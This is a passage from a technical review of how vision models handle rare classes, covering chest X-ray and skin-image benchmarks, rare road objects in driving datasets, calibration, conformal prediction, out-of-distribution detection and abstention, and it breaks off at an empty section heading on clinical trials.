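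With so few cases, one image can change the results a lot. If the winning model had ranked the hydropneumothorax image 77th, as the second-placed model apparently did, its score on very rare findings would have been 0.66 instead of 0.83. Yet 77th out of 1,400 is still a fairly good position, corresponding to an AUROC of about 0.95 for that finding.

Nearly all of the winner's lead comes from these six findings. Averaged over the other 24, the top two models score almost the same, 0.525 and 0.522. The winner came first on four of the six and second on the other two, so its lead can't be due entirely to one lucky image. But the test has too few positive images to show that the lead would hold on new patients.

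Dong and colleagues estimate uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the test images, but this doesn't solve the problem of having only one positive X-ray for the finding. The winning model still ranks that X-ray first in any sample that includes copies of it, and the team leaves the finding out of the average when a sample omits it.

### Visibility and label quality

A finding's visibility seems to matter at least as much as its frequency. The winner's average precision was 0.965 for support devices, 0.931 for central venous catheters and 0.899 for sternotomy (traces of surgery through the breastbone), but 0.479 for nodules and 0.129 for masses. Devices are not especially common in this dataset. Each must appear in fewer than 10% of images, because the scores in the "common" column match the means of just three findings (an elongated aorta, an enlarged heart and fluid around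 the lungs). But metal and plastic stand out on an X-ray, while a rib can obscure a small nodule.

No model scored above 0.129 on masses, which is probably a more serious concern than the "very rare" column because a mass in the lung may be cancer. An azygos lobe is harmless but counts just as much in the mAP.

Errors in the training labels could also lower the scores on rare findings. Suppose a disease is visible in 143 of the training X-rays, or 0.1%. If the software that reads the reports wrongly assigns the disease to 0.1% of the other X-rays, it adds about 143 false positives, and half of the images labeled with the disease are wrong. The same error rate would hardly affect a disease with 20,000 true examples. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their training labels contain errors of this kind.

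*MONICA* (2024) compares more than 30 training methods on 12 medical datasets. One dataset is a version of the ISIC 2019 collection of skin-lesion photographs with images deliberately removed. This experiment separates the effect of frequency from that of visibility better than the competition can. The training set has eight diagnoses and an imbalance ratio of 100, 200 or 500, and the test set has 100 images of each diagnosis. Each cell gives accuracy in percent for head, medium and tail classes.

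| Training method | Ratio 100 | Ratio 200 | Ratio 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.0 / 60.7 / 38.3 | 78.5 / 56.7 / 27.0 | 78.0 / 46.7 / 12.7 |
| Balanced softmax | 62.5 / 54.3 / 61.0 | 77.0 / 53.7 / 55.0 | 62.0 / 49.7 / 41.7 |
| GCL | 57.5 / 63.3 / 71.3 | 71.0 / 56.7 / 64.3 | 63.5 / 55.0 / 46.0 |

When the imbalance ratio rises from 100 to 500, accuracy with ordinary training falls by two thirds on the rare diagnoses and barely changes on the common ones, even though the diagnoses themselves are no harder to recognise. This is good evidence that skew and scarcity cause misses in medical images as well as in everyday photographs. GCL, which adds random noise to the logits (more for rare classes) and then retrains the final layer, recovers much of the loss on the rare diagnoses but lowers accuracy on the common ones by 7.5 to 21.5 points.

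### Six findings without training labels

The competition's other task tested models on six findings that had no labels in training. The leading teams used vision-language models. The winning model had an mAP of 0.432, an AUROC of 0.807 and a sensitivity of 0.102.

Its mAP of 0.432 isn't directly comparable with the 0.585 for labelled findings, because chance levels differ. Several entries that ranked the images no better than chance scored about 0.06 on the labelled findings and about 0.17 on these six. The chance level was higher for the six because the organisers built the test sets from X-rays that showed at least one of them, and 71% of those X-rays showed scoliosis.

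| Finding | Positive test images (of 384) | Average precision expected by chance | Winner's average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoliosis | 273 | 0.71 | 0.878 |
| Bulla (an air pocket in the lung) | 36 | 0.09 | 0.640 |
| Goitre | 36 | 0.09 | 0.617 |
| Adenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes) | 25 | 0.07 | 0.305 |
| Osteopenia (low bone density) | 14 | 0.04 | 0.127 |
| Infarction | 3 | 0.01 | 0.023 |

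The results for bullae and goitre are impressive for a model that had no labelled examples. The scoliosis score is less impressive than it looks, and three infarctions are too few to support any conclusion.

X-rays without these findings would be much more common in a clinic than in the test, which has about 10 X-rays without a goitre for every one with it. If one patient in 1,000 had a visible goitre, the clinic would have 999 X-rays without a goitre for every one with it. At the same threshold, the model would then produce roughly 100 times as many false alarms per true case, assuming that it gave the extra X-rays similar scores.

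The correct answers are also less certain for these findings. Two radiologists each reviewed 159 candidate X-rays for the part of the test set that came from a different hospital. They disagreed on 53, and a third radiologist confirmed 49 of those. These 49 make up most of the 79 X-rays in that part of the test set, so some of the model's apparent errors may be on images that experts disagree about.

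### Hidden subgroups and misleading cues

Neither task would reveal a rare subgroup inside a labelled class. In 2019, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues looked for such subgroups by having a radiologist add finer labels to existing test sets. One model they examined detects hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.994 and a sensitivity of 98.1%. Its sensitivity was only 91.1% for cervical fractures (those through the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% for fractures the radiologist judged subtle. Of the 643 fractures, 81 were cervical, but by these figures they account for about 7 of the 12 the model missed.

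Rarity alone doesn't explain the pattern. The least common location, below the bony prominences at the top of the thigh bone, had only 29 fractures and a sensitivity of 95.7%, or about one miss. In a separate dataset of bone and joint X-rays, images with metal hardware were only 11% of the abnormal cases, but a model detected them best (AUROC 0.98). Degenerative joint disease was 43% of the abnormal cases, and the model did worst on it (AUROC 0.76). The disease's signs are subtle, and only 60% of the cases were labeled "abnormal".

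In Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' most worrying example, a widely used type of chest X-ray model detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on cases with a chest drain and 0.77 on cases without one. Precision was 0.90 on cases with a drain and 0.60 on those without.

The drain example involves a misleading cue as much as rarity. A drain is much easier to see than a thin line of air beside the lung, so a model can lower its training loss by detecting drains. Untreated patients made up a fifth of the pneumothorax cases in the test set, which is not rare by the standards of long-tailed datasets. Even if treated and untreated cases had been equally common, a drain would still have been strong evidence of pneumothorax.

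The distinction affects which remedy will work. Raising the pneumothorax score on every image, as logit adjustment does, would flag more untreated patients but would not improve their ranking relative to healthy people. Training on images that show the disease without a drain, or a drain in place after the lung has re-expanded, would probably help more. Another possible explanation for the figures is that doctors may leave small pneumothoraces undrained, and these would be harder to see in any case. Researchers could test for this by digitally removing the drains and measuring how far the scores fell.

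Two audits from 2026 show that models still fail on subgroups, though not mainly because the subgroups are rare. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, studied images of eyes, skin and chests, with subgroups such as age, sex, camera type and the position of a skin lesion. They tested several training methods meant to protect weak subgroups. One of the better ones, DPE, had the following results in percent:

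| Images | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy on the worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Eye | 84.6 | 66.9 |
| Skin | 71.9 | 39.1 |
| Chest | 84.6 | 69.6 |

Hospitals often don't record the attributes needed for such an audit, so Li and colleagues developed a method, CAPRA, that estimates them from the image. Adding it to DPE raised accuracy on the worst subgroup to 79.0%, 49.4% and 71.5%, but with another training method it lowered the result on chest X-rays from 77.7% to 74.5%. The audit also leaves out subgroups with too few images to measure reliably, so it can't detect poor accuracy on the rarest kinds of patient.

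In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), of the company AZmed, found failures without class imbalance. They trained models on three common findings, with equal numbers of positive and negative images, and grouped the test images by how much fine and coarse detail each contained. The AUROC varied more between these groups than between random groups with the same sizes and class proportions. Images with unusual mixes of detail often had a much lower AUROC, though in a few cases it was higher. A model may therefore fail on an uncommon kind of image of a common disease, and a developer who only counted the images of each disease would not notice.

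### Rare road objects on nuScenes

The gap between common and rare classes is larger in driving datasets. Ma and colleagues retrained many detectors on 18 nuScenes classes instead of the usual 10, and have since added models published in 2026. One of these, CCF, which combines cameras and lidar, has an mAP of 79.8% on the classes with more than 50,000 labelled boxes and 9.2% on those with fewer than 5,000.

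Their own method, late fusion, trains a camera detector and a lidar detector separately and then combines their outputs. It raises the mAP on the rare classes to 29.2% and scores 80.7% on the common ones. The table compares its average precision, in percent, with that of CMT, a 2023 detector that also uses both sensors.

| Class | CMT | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.7 | 89.2 |
| Car | 88.6 | 88.5 |
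| Construction worker | 34.4 | 63.9 |
| Stroller | 0.9 | 45.4 |
| Personal mobility device, such as a scooter | 4.1 | 42.3 |
| Child | 4.7 | 32.1 |
| Emergency vehicle | 6.9 | 28.0 |
| Police officer | 7.3 | 16.1 |
| Debris | 4.6 | 11.4 |

These scores are average precision, which falls when a detector misses an object, but also when it produces a false alarm, mislabels an object or places it too far from its true position. A score of 32.1% for children therefore does not mean that the detector misses two thirds of them.

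As on X-rays, a class's frequency doesn't fully determine how it ranks. The dataset has about twice as many boxes for children as for strollers, but late fusion scores higher on strollers. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because a small child close to the camera looks much like a tall adult further away.

Lidar measures distance accurately, but Ma and colleagues note that even people struggle to find strollers in lidar data. Cameras record colour and texture, which help to identify an object, but they estimate distance poorly. With lidar alone, the detector has an mAP of 4.3% on the rare classes. Adding the camera detector raises this to 16.9%, and training the camera detector on more driving images raises it to 23.5%. Better rules for combining the two sensors' scores account for the rest of the improvement.

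In one experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced the camera detector's output with the correct boxes and labels, and the mAP on rare classes rose to 73.6%. Late fusion only keeps, relabels or rescores boxes that the lidar detector already produced, so the lidar detector must have located most of these rare objects, and the main weakness was in recognising what they were.

The 29.2% may be slightly too high. Ma and colleagues tune some settings separately for each class to maximise its average precision on a validation set, and report their results on the official nuScenes validation set. If the two sets are the same, the tuning would especially favour the rare classes, because a few objects can change their scores by chance.

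Models trained on web images also help. In *FOMO-3D*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2026), most of them at the self-driving company Waabi, added OWLv2, a vision-language detector trained on more than 10 billion captioned images. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, FOMO-3D has an mAP of 27.6% on the rare classes, three times that of CCF. This agrees with earlier evidence that web pretraining narrows the gap between head and tail classes without closing it.

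### Wheelchairs, strollers and children

Argoverse 2, another public driving dataset, has 26 classes, including wheelchairs, which are not among the 18 nuScenes classes. *Voxel Densification for Serialized 3D Object Detection* (2025) lists the average precision of CenterPoint, an older lidar detector, on Argoverse 2 as 67.6% for ordinary vehicles, 46.5% for pedestrians, 3.9% for dogs, and 0.5% each for strollers and wheelchairs.

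These scores are low partly because the baseline is weak. Its mAP over all 26 classes is 22.0%, measured at ranges of up to 200 metres. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) reports 44.0% for a more careful implementation of the same detector, tested only on objects within 50 metres, and 47.0% after training it on broader categories as well as specific ones. So 0.5% is a poor guide to how well a current detector can recognise a nearby wheelchair.

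The evidence is mixed on whether more data would solve the problem. Ma and colleagues found that CenterPoint had an mAP of 30.2% on the rare classes in Argoverse 2 and 3.5% on those in nuScenes. They think this is probably because Argoverse 2 has more examples of each rare class. But *Argoverse 2* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports poor performance on strollers, wheelchairs and dogs "despite significant amounts of training data". Both findings could be true, since more examples may help a good deal but still leave small objects hard to recognise.

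Detectors that accept text prompts may do better. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (2025), a review of systems for protecting pedestrians and cyclists, describes Grounding DINO as identifying wheelchair users. That shows it can recognise some of them, but assessing its safety would require knowing how many it misses, at what distance, and how often it raises false alarms.

Late fusion recognises children much less well at a distance. Within 30 metres, its average precision is 37.0% for children and 90.2% for adults. Beyond 30 metres, the figures are 1.5% and 63.9%. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds. However, many of the distant children may be detected as adults, and a car would probably still brake for them.

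### Harmless and dangerous label errors

Standard average precision counts a stroller as not found whether the detector labels it "pedestrian" or produces no box. The car still registers a mislabeled stroller as something it must not hit, but it may not slow down if there is no box.

Vision models often mislabel rare objects as a similar common class. Ma and colleagues found that their detector most often confused emergency vehicles with cars, and police officers and construction workers with adults. The danger of such an error depends on how the driving software uses the label. A car that mistakes an ambulance for an ordinary vehicle would avoid hitting it but might not give way. If it mistakes a police officer for an ordinary pedestrian, it might not stop when the officer signals. If it mistakes a child for an adult, it might predict that the child will keep walking in a straight line.

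Overreacting to road debris and failing to react to it can both cause crashes. A car that brakes hard for a plastic bag could cause a rear-end collision, while one that ignores a piece of metal could hit it at full speed.

Ma and colleagues propose a version of average precision that gives partial credit for near misses, using a tree of categories in which "child" and "adult" are both kinds of pedestrian. Under the strict version, a box labelled "child" on an adult is a false alarm. Under the first relaxed version, the metric ignores that box, because the two classes are siblings in the tree. Under the most relaxed version, it ignores a "child" box on any labelled object. Late fusion's scores, in percent, are:

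| Class | Strict | Siblings ignored | All other classes ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 32.1 | 44.7 | 44.9 |
| Stroller | 45.4 | 48.3 | 48.6 |
| Construction worker | 63.9 | 73.5 | 76.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from ignoring siblings, so when the detector wrongly outputs a rare label, the object is often something similar.

But the metric doesn't measure the error that matters most for safety. As Ma and colleagues define it, only a box labelled "child" can count as finding a child. If the detector labels a child "adult", the relaxed version removes the penalty from the adult score but still counts the child as missed. A detector could therefore score 44.7% because it puts a box on nearly every child but often gets the label wrong, or because it overlooks many children completely.

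A more useful measure would be the share of children for whom the detector draws any box that would make the car brake. The closest published figure is the lidar detector's average sensitivity of 95.5% for all pedestrians, whatever label it gives them. If this average is over individual people, children barely affect it, because they are less than 1% of the pedestrians in nuScenes.

The choice of metric can also favour the more dangerous design. Late fusion deletes every camera detection that has no matching lidar detection, on the grounds that most of these are false alarms. This raises its average precision but also deletes real objects. Ma and colleagues show examples in which the camera detected partly hidden cars, lidar did not, and the combined system missed them. Yang and colleagues object that lidar can't be relied on to find small or distant objects. FOMO-3D can keep an object that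 only the camera detected, and estimates its distance from the image. It scores slightly lower than late fusion on the rare classes, but this doesn't show that it misses more rare objects.

### Road hazards and the search for rare scenes

Some hazards don't belong to any class in a standard dataset. *Lost and Found* and *StreetHazards* contain images with unexpected objects, and *DADA-2000* contains video recorded before accidents. *UniUGP* (2025), from ByteDance's research group, uses all three to train and test a driving model. It also uses a Waymo dataset of 4,021 driving segments with events that make up less than 0.003% of daily driving.

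The task on the Waymo dataset is to predict the car's path over the next five seconds. A classification error, such as mistaking a stroller for a pedestrian, doesn't lower the score if the predicted path is still right. But the recording doesn't change when the model predicts a different path, so the test can't show whether another driver would have braked in time or whether the car would have recovered from a mistake.

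Developers have to find rare scenes before they can test on them. *SearchAD* (2026) tests how well models can search a large collection of driving images for particular objects. The listed methods score from 22 to 61 for traffic cones but only from 0.4 to 2.3 for shopping trolleys. For police motorcycles they score from 0.6 to 45, so the choice of method can matter a lot. Rare objects are harder to find in any ranked list, as with average precision on X-rays, and a low score here does not mean that a car's detector would miss the object. But a company searching its recordings for shopping trolleys may have to look through many irrelevant images, and may find mainly the trolleys that its models already recognise.

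### From benchmark scores to misses in use

The results on X-rays and road objects are good evidence that specialised models from 2026 still perform worse on many rare classes, but they don't establish how often a product misses those classes. The detectors that Ma and colleagues compare learned mostly from nuScenes, a dataset recorded by two cars. A company with a large fleet could collect many more examples of strollers and wheelchairs. But a product also has to run in real time, and late fusion takes about 360 milliseconds per frame even when its two detectors run in parallel. A car at 50 km/h travels 5 metres in that time. Ma and colleagues say that existing methods need further engineering before deployment.

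Benchmarks also score each frame separately, while a car has many chances to detect the same object. If a detector misses a stroller in half of all frames and the misses are independent, it will miss the stroller in ten frames in a row about 0.1% of the time. If it misses because the stroller has an unusual shape or is partly hidden, the error may recur in every frame, and the chance of missing all ten could be close to 50%. Average precision is the same in both cases. A more informative test would follow each rare object from when it first becomes visible and record whether the car detects it early enough to stop.

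Medical benchmarks leave out similar information. The competition models received one X-ray at a time, without the patient's symptoms, and no radiologist reviewed their predictions. If a model misses a nodule, the harm may be small if a radiologist sees it anyway, but it may be great if the model's negative prediction leads the radiologist to look less carefully.

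## Tests of whether models signal uncertainty on rare cases

A model that often misses a rare class can still be fairly safe if its confidence is low whenever it is wrong. Software can then send those cases to a radiologist, for example, or slow a self-driving car down. If a model is 99% confident that a scan with a tumour is clear, nothing triggers a second look. Low confidence on errors doesn't reduce the number of misses, but it makes them more likely to be caught. Models' confidence tends to be least reliable on rare classes, where it would help most.

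### Calibration by class

A model has good calibration if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that 90% of its predictions with 90% confidence are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $n$ predictions into bins by confidence, find the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and average these differences in proportion to bin size:

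$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model labels 10,000 images, each with 90% confidence. Of these, 9,800 belong to common classes, and the model gets 8,918 of them right (91%). The other 200 belong to a rare class, and it gets 82 right (41%). Its overall accuracy is 90%, the same as its confidence, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But on the rare class, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 49 percentage points. A rule that refers every prediction below 80% confidence would catch none of the 118 errors on that class.

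Even a model with exactly correct probabilities can be confidently wrong on a rare class. In the earlier example of 99 common and 20 rare images that look alike, such a model mislabels all 20 rare ones with 83% confidence. Lowering the threshold for the rare class can help, but recalibration can't, because the probability is already right for the group as a whole.

In *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification*, Li and Zhang (2025) measured calibration separately for head, medium and tail classes, probably on CIFAR-100-LT. They also report an AUC, presumably the chance that a correct prediction has higher confidence than a wrong one. All figures are percentages.

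| Source of the confidence score | ECE, head / medium / tail | AUC, head / medium / tail |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 11.5 / 18.3 / 36.8 | 88 / 81 / 62 |
| Evidential method | 10.3 / 22.0 / 34.5 | 85 / 80 / 68 |
| Li and Zhang's ensemble of networks | 6.4 / 11.1 / 16.7 | 88 / 82 / 63 |

With ordinary confidence scores, calibration error is three times as large on tail classes as on head classes. The ensemble more than halves calibration error on the tail but barely changes the AUC there, which matters more for deciding which cases to refer. A method that lowers confidence equally on all tail images improves calibration but still can't separate errors from correct answers.

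A low ECE can also come from a useless model. In an experiment with ten classes and an imbalance ratio of 30, *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026) reports small calibration errors for several models whose balanced accuracy was only about 16%. These models gave every class a probability close to 10%.

Developers often recalibrate a trained model by temperature scaling, which divides all its logits by one constant chosen on held-out images. If most of those images show common classes, the constant will mainly suit those classes. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that most of the recalibration methods it compared got sharply worse on CIFAR-100-LT as the imbalance went from mild to extreme, but it doesn't break the results down by class.

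### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, say 90%. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Train a classifier and set aside $n$ labelled images that it has not seen, called the calibration set.
2. Score each calibration image as one minus the probability the model gives to its true label. A high score means that the true label looked unlikely to the model.
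3. Sort the scores and take the one in position $0.9 \times (n+1)$, rounded up, as the threshold. With 999 images, this is the 900th smallest.
4. For a new image, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 20%.

If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This holds for any classifier, although an inaccurate one needs larger prediction sets.

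The 90% is an average over all images, so it depends mostly on the common classes. Suppose 200 of 10,000 images (2%) belong to a rare class, and the prediction sets contain the true label for only 100 of them. If the sets also contain the true label for 8,900 of the other 9,800 images (90.8%), the average is still 90%. The sets could even omit the true label for every rare-class image and still reach 90% by containing it for about 91.8% of the others.

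Ding and colleagues found this pattern on Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of photographs of 1,081 plant species:

| Method, with a 90% overall target | Average labels per set | Species whose label is in at most half of their sets |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all species | 1.57 | 421 |
| One threshold, after dividing each probability by the class prior | 2.57 | 180 |
| A separate threshold for each species | 780 | 0 |

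Dividing by the prior is the same correction as logit adjustment. Here it more than halves the number of badly served species but adds one label per set. The species counts are rough because 69% of the species have fewer than ten test images.

### Why each class needs its own calibration images

Separate thresholds give a guarantee for every class, but they require enough calibration images of each one. With $n_y$ images of a class, the threshold for a 90% guarantee is the score in position $0.9 \times (n_y+1)$, rounded up. For eight images that is position 9, which doesn't exist, so the threshold becomes infinite and every prediction set includes the label. The minimum is nine images for a 90% guarantee, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. A prediction set of 780 plant species satisfies the guarantee mostly by listing rare species regardless of what the photograph shows.

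Rare classes seldom have many images left to hold out, because training uses most of them. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) reports a median of three held-out images per class on Pl@ntNet-300K and two on iNaturalist 2018.

*Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (Liu, Huang and Ong, AAAI 2026) proposes a remedy called TACP, which penalises the labels of common classes when the model ranks them low for an image. This removes some common labels from the prediction sets. To keep overall coverage (the share of sets that contain the true label) at 90%, the calibration step then has to loosen the threshold, which lets in more rare labels.

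TACP, using a score based on label rank, cut the difference in coverage between head and tail classes from 8.8 points to 1.0 on a version of ImageNet-LT with an imbalance ratio of 25. The average prediction set grew from 23.2 labels to 25.6. But using just two thresholds, one for all head classes and one for all tail classes, cut the difference to 1.9 points with an average of 24.1 labels. Most of the benefit seems to come from pooling the tail classes, which gives them enough calibration images to share.

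An individual tail class can still do badly when the tail as a whole does well. A second version, sTACP, scales the penalty with each class's frequency to even out results across individual classes. With one scoring rule, it reduced the average gap per class from 19.0 to 15.9 points and barely changed the size of the sets (from 35.6 labels to 36.5). With another rule, the gap fell from 18.9 to 16.0 points, but the sets grew from 15.3 labels to 37.6. Using a separate threshold for each class produced sets of about 944 of the 1,000 labels.

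The remaining gap of 16 points may be mostly noise. The test set has only 2,453 images for 1,000 classes, and a class with two test images can only have a measured coverage of 0%, 50% or 100%. If the true coverage were 90% for every such class, the measured values would still differ from 90% by about 16 points on average. Similarly, with fewer than about 35 test images per class, Octadion and colleagues could not show an improvement in the worst class, even for a method with access to the test labels.

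Octadion and colleagues also tried to predict thresholds for classes with no calibration images. They used the classifier's weights, reasoning that a class whose weight vector is close to those of other classes is easy to confuse and needs a looser threshold. On ImageNet classes whose calibration images they had deleted, coverage of the worst class rose by 5.8 points (interval 0.6 to 11.0) at the same average set size. It didn't improve on iNaturalist 2018.

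A compromise is to guarantee the unweighted average of the class coverages, as *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) does. This stops common classes from dominating the average, but an average of 90% over 1,000 classes could still leave 100 classes with no coverage.

Medical images also differ between hospitals. Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, calibrated models on one collection of skin images and tested them on others. With BiomedCLIP, a medical vision-language model, one recent conformal method produced sets that included the correct diagnosis in 96.4% of cases overall, but in only 77.0% of cases of actinic keratosis, a kind of sun damage that can turn into cancer. The sets contained an average of 5.95 of the seven possible diagnoses.

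They also tested sTACP and averaged the results over four models. Coverage of the worst class was 92.6% on one collection, with an average of 6.74 of the seven labels in each set, and 82.1% on another, with an average of 4.53 of five. The class with the worst coverage differed between models and was not necessarily rare in the calibration data, so a correction based on class frequency may improve coverage for the wrong class.

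### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system can try to recognise that an image belongs to none of its classes, rather than list possible labels for it. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues at Google, 2021) applied it to rare skin conditions. The 26 most common conditions accounted for about 80% of cases in a remote dermatology service. Hundreds of others made up the rest, each too rare to train a classifier on.

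Roy and colleagues treated 199 rare conditions as outliers. They trained the model on some of them, with a separate "abstain" output for each. The test used different rare conditions, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising the training outliers. They report that their method worked better than earlier methods that also trained on outliers. They also think the test may understate performance in a clinic, where some of the training outliers would reappear.

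The task gets harder if the model must recognise some rare conditions and reject others. A confidence-based detector rejects images whose highest class probability is low, but images from rare known classes often get low probabilities too. *VMF-GOS* (2026) describes detectors rejecting images from rare known classes and accepting images from unknown classes as members of common ones.

Distance-based detectors have a different weakness. The Mahalanobis detector, a standard example, measures how far an image's features are from each class's average, relative to how much the class varies in each direction. If a class has only five training images, they can show variation in at most four directions, while the network's feature space may have hundreds. A new image of that class can differ from the five in some other direction and so appear very far from the class average.

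Peng, Chen and Gu (*Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, 2026) showed that part of this problem is in the detector, not the trained network. On CIFAR-100-LT, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 50.4% for separating known from unknown images, which is chance level. Because the length of the feature vectors varied with class frequency, they rescaled all the vectors to the same length. They also estimated the variation in the features from all classes together. These changes raised the AUROC to 78.4% without retraining.

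The best combination tested had an AUROC of 82.6%. At the threshold where it accepted 95% of known images, it also accepted 45.6% of unknown ones. Like a conformal guarantee, the 95% is an average over all known images, so a detector can reach it while failing on rare classes. If images came in the training proportions of CIFAR-100-LT, the rarest third of classes would make up about 4% of the total, so a detector could reject every image from those classes and still accept more than 95% of known images.

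Results on medical images are much worse. Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026), in *MARVEL*, trained six methods on such images with an imbalance ratio of 50. The last two columns show results for their own method, MARVEL, which performed best of the six on unseen classes.

| Training images | AUROC on unseen classes, all six methods | Unseen-class images accepted when 95% of known ones are | AUROC on everyday photographs |
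|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 45–54% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Retina | 50–60% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Bowel tissue | 52–69% | 83.9% | 99.9% |

MARVEL distinguishes everyday photographs from skin lesions perfectly, but it is little better than chance at distinguishing unseen skin conditions from known ones. A benchmark that used only everyday photographs as outliers would therefore overstate MARVEL's readiness for clinical use.

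The experiment doesn't show that skew caused the failure, because it didn't include a model trained on balanced data for comparison. The unseen classes also included ordinary moles and normal bowel tissue, which are not rare. In the published list for the skin test, melanoma appears as both a known and an unseen class. If this is not a misprint, some of the "unseen" images showed a condition the model had trained on, which would push the AUROC towards chance.

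### Abstaining and the gap between groups

Selective prediction is the simplest way to use uncertainty. The model answers when its confidence is above a threshold and abstains otherwise. This usually raises accuracy on the cases it answers, but most of the improvement can be in the common classes.

Letting a model abstain when its confidence is low can widen the accuracy gap between common and rare images. The earlier model was 91% accurate on 9,800 common images and 41% accurate on 200 rare ones. If it abstains on 60% of its errors and 10% of its correct answers on common images, its accuracy on the common images it still answers rises to 95.8%. If its confidence on rare images is unrelated to whether it is right, abstaining removes the same proportion of errors and correct answers, so its accuracy on them stays at 41% and the gap widens from 50 points to 55.

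Abstention can even lower accuracy on the rare class if the model is more confident when it is wrong. For example, a model that relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax may be very confident that patients without a drain are healthy, and abstain mostly on cases it would have diagnosed correctly. If it abstained on half of its 82 correct answers and a tenth of its 118 errors, accuracy on the rare class would drop from 41% to 28%.

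Li and Zhang's AUC figures are indirect evidence that abstention widens the error gap between head and tail classes, since confidence separated right from wrong answers much better on head classes (88%) than on tail classes (62%). But abstention could still narrow the gap in some models, because an AUC of 62% is above chance and tail classes have more errors to remove. A developer can check by measuring the errors that remain after abstention separately for each class.

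### Decisions that weigh the cost of each error

Li and Zhang mainly propose changing which answer the model gives, with no option to abstain. A user fills in a table with a value for every combination of true class and decision: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a tolerable error, and down to −1 for a dangerous one, such as labelling a rare disease as a common harmless condition. Both training and the final decision use the table. This allows more detail than a single ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm. An airport, for example, could penalise mistaking a bird for a plane but not the reverse.

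They measure the result with the False Head Rate, the share of tail-class images that the model assigns to a head class. On CIFAR-100-LT, adding penalties for such errors lowered the rate from 39.1% to 32.1%, averaged over three definitions of the tail, and overall accuracy stayed at 49.9%. They also tested the method on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images with an imbalance ratio of about 60, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. There, the rate was 47.0% with ordinary training and 28.5% with their method.

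On the same skin images, a simple reweighting method had almost the same accuracy on tail classes as their method (44.0% against 44.1%), but a higher False Head Rate, at 36.7%. Their method's advantage on rare conditions was therefore mostly that more of its errors were confusions with other rare conditions. Such errors are safer if every rare label leads to the same next step, such as a biopsy.

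The decision rule is also puzzling because, as printed, it multiplies the values in the table by the logarithms of the probabilities. Suppose a common and a rare class each have a probability of 50%, and labelling a rare case "common" has a value of −1. The rule gives "common" a score of $\log 0.5 - \log 0.5 = 0$ and "rare" a score of $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$, so it chooses "common". Multiplying by the probabilities instead would give "common" 0 and "rare" 0.5, so the rule would choose "rare", as intended. The False Head Rate fell anyway, so the code may apply the penalties differently from the formula.

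### What abstention costs in referrals

Abstention can compensate for a model's misses only when its confidence on them is low. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 scans, 100 of which show disease, and its model misses 40 of those. The hospital sends the 13,000 scans with the lowest confidence to a radiologist. If these include half of the misses, the radiologist finds 20 more patients, one for every 650 readings. If misses are no more likely than other scans to have low confidence, the radiologist finds about five, one for every 2,500 readings, which is no better than reading scans at random.

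CALCoDe, Akhtar and Tanveer's own method, referred an average of 13% of cases on the first of their two skin collections and achieved 97.0% coverage of the worst class, averaged over four models. But for the cases it did not refer, it returned an average of 6.71 of the seven possible diagnoses, so a doctor would have to examine most of those patients too. On the second collection, it referred 32% of cases and returned an average of 4.99 of five diagnoses for the rest. With one of the four models, it referred only 0.9% of cases, but its sets contained practically every diagnosis. A low referral rate is therefore useful only if the remaining answers are specific enough to act on.

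Akhtar and Tanveer conclude that adjusting thresholds after training can't separate diagnoses that the model's features don't distinguish. Referral may be a reasonable substitute for accuracy on rare cases that the model represents as unusual, if the hospital has enough staff. It is a poor substitute when the model represents rare cases as similar to healthy ones, because the hospital could catch them only by also referring a large share of its healthy patients.

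Self-driving cars are harder to design so that they refer uncertain cases to a person. A car can slow down, stop or ask a remote worker for help, but even at city speeds the worker may not be able to answer in time. Slowing down is quicker, but a car that slowed down for 13% of the objects it encountered would be hard to use.

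## Clinical trials and monitoring of medical image AI

Hospitals use commercial software to read mammograms, retinal photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of skin lesions. These products miss some uncommon conditions, especially ones they were not designed to detect. There is much less evidence on whether the misses harm patients, because few studies include enough people with a rare condition or follow them for long enough.

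### What each kind of study can detect

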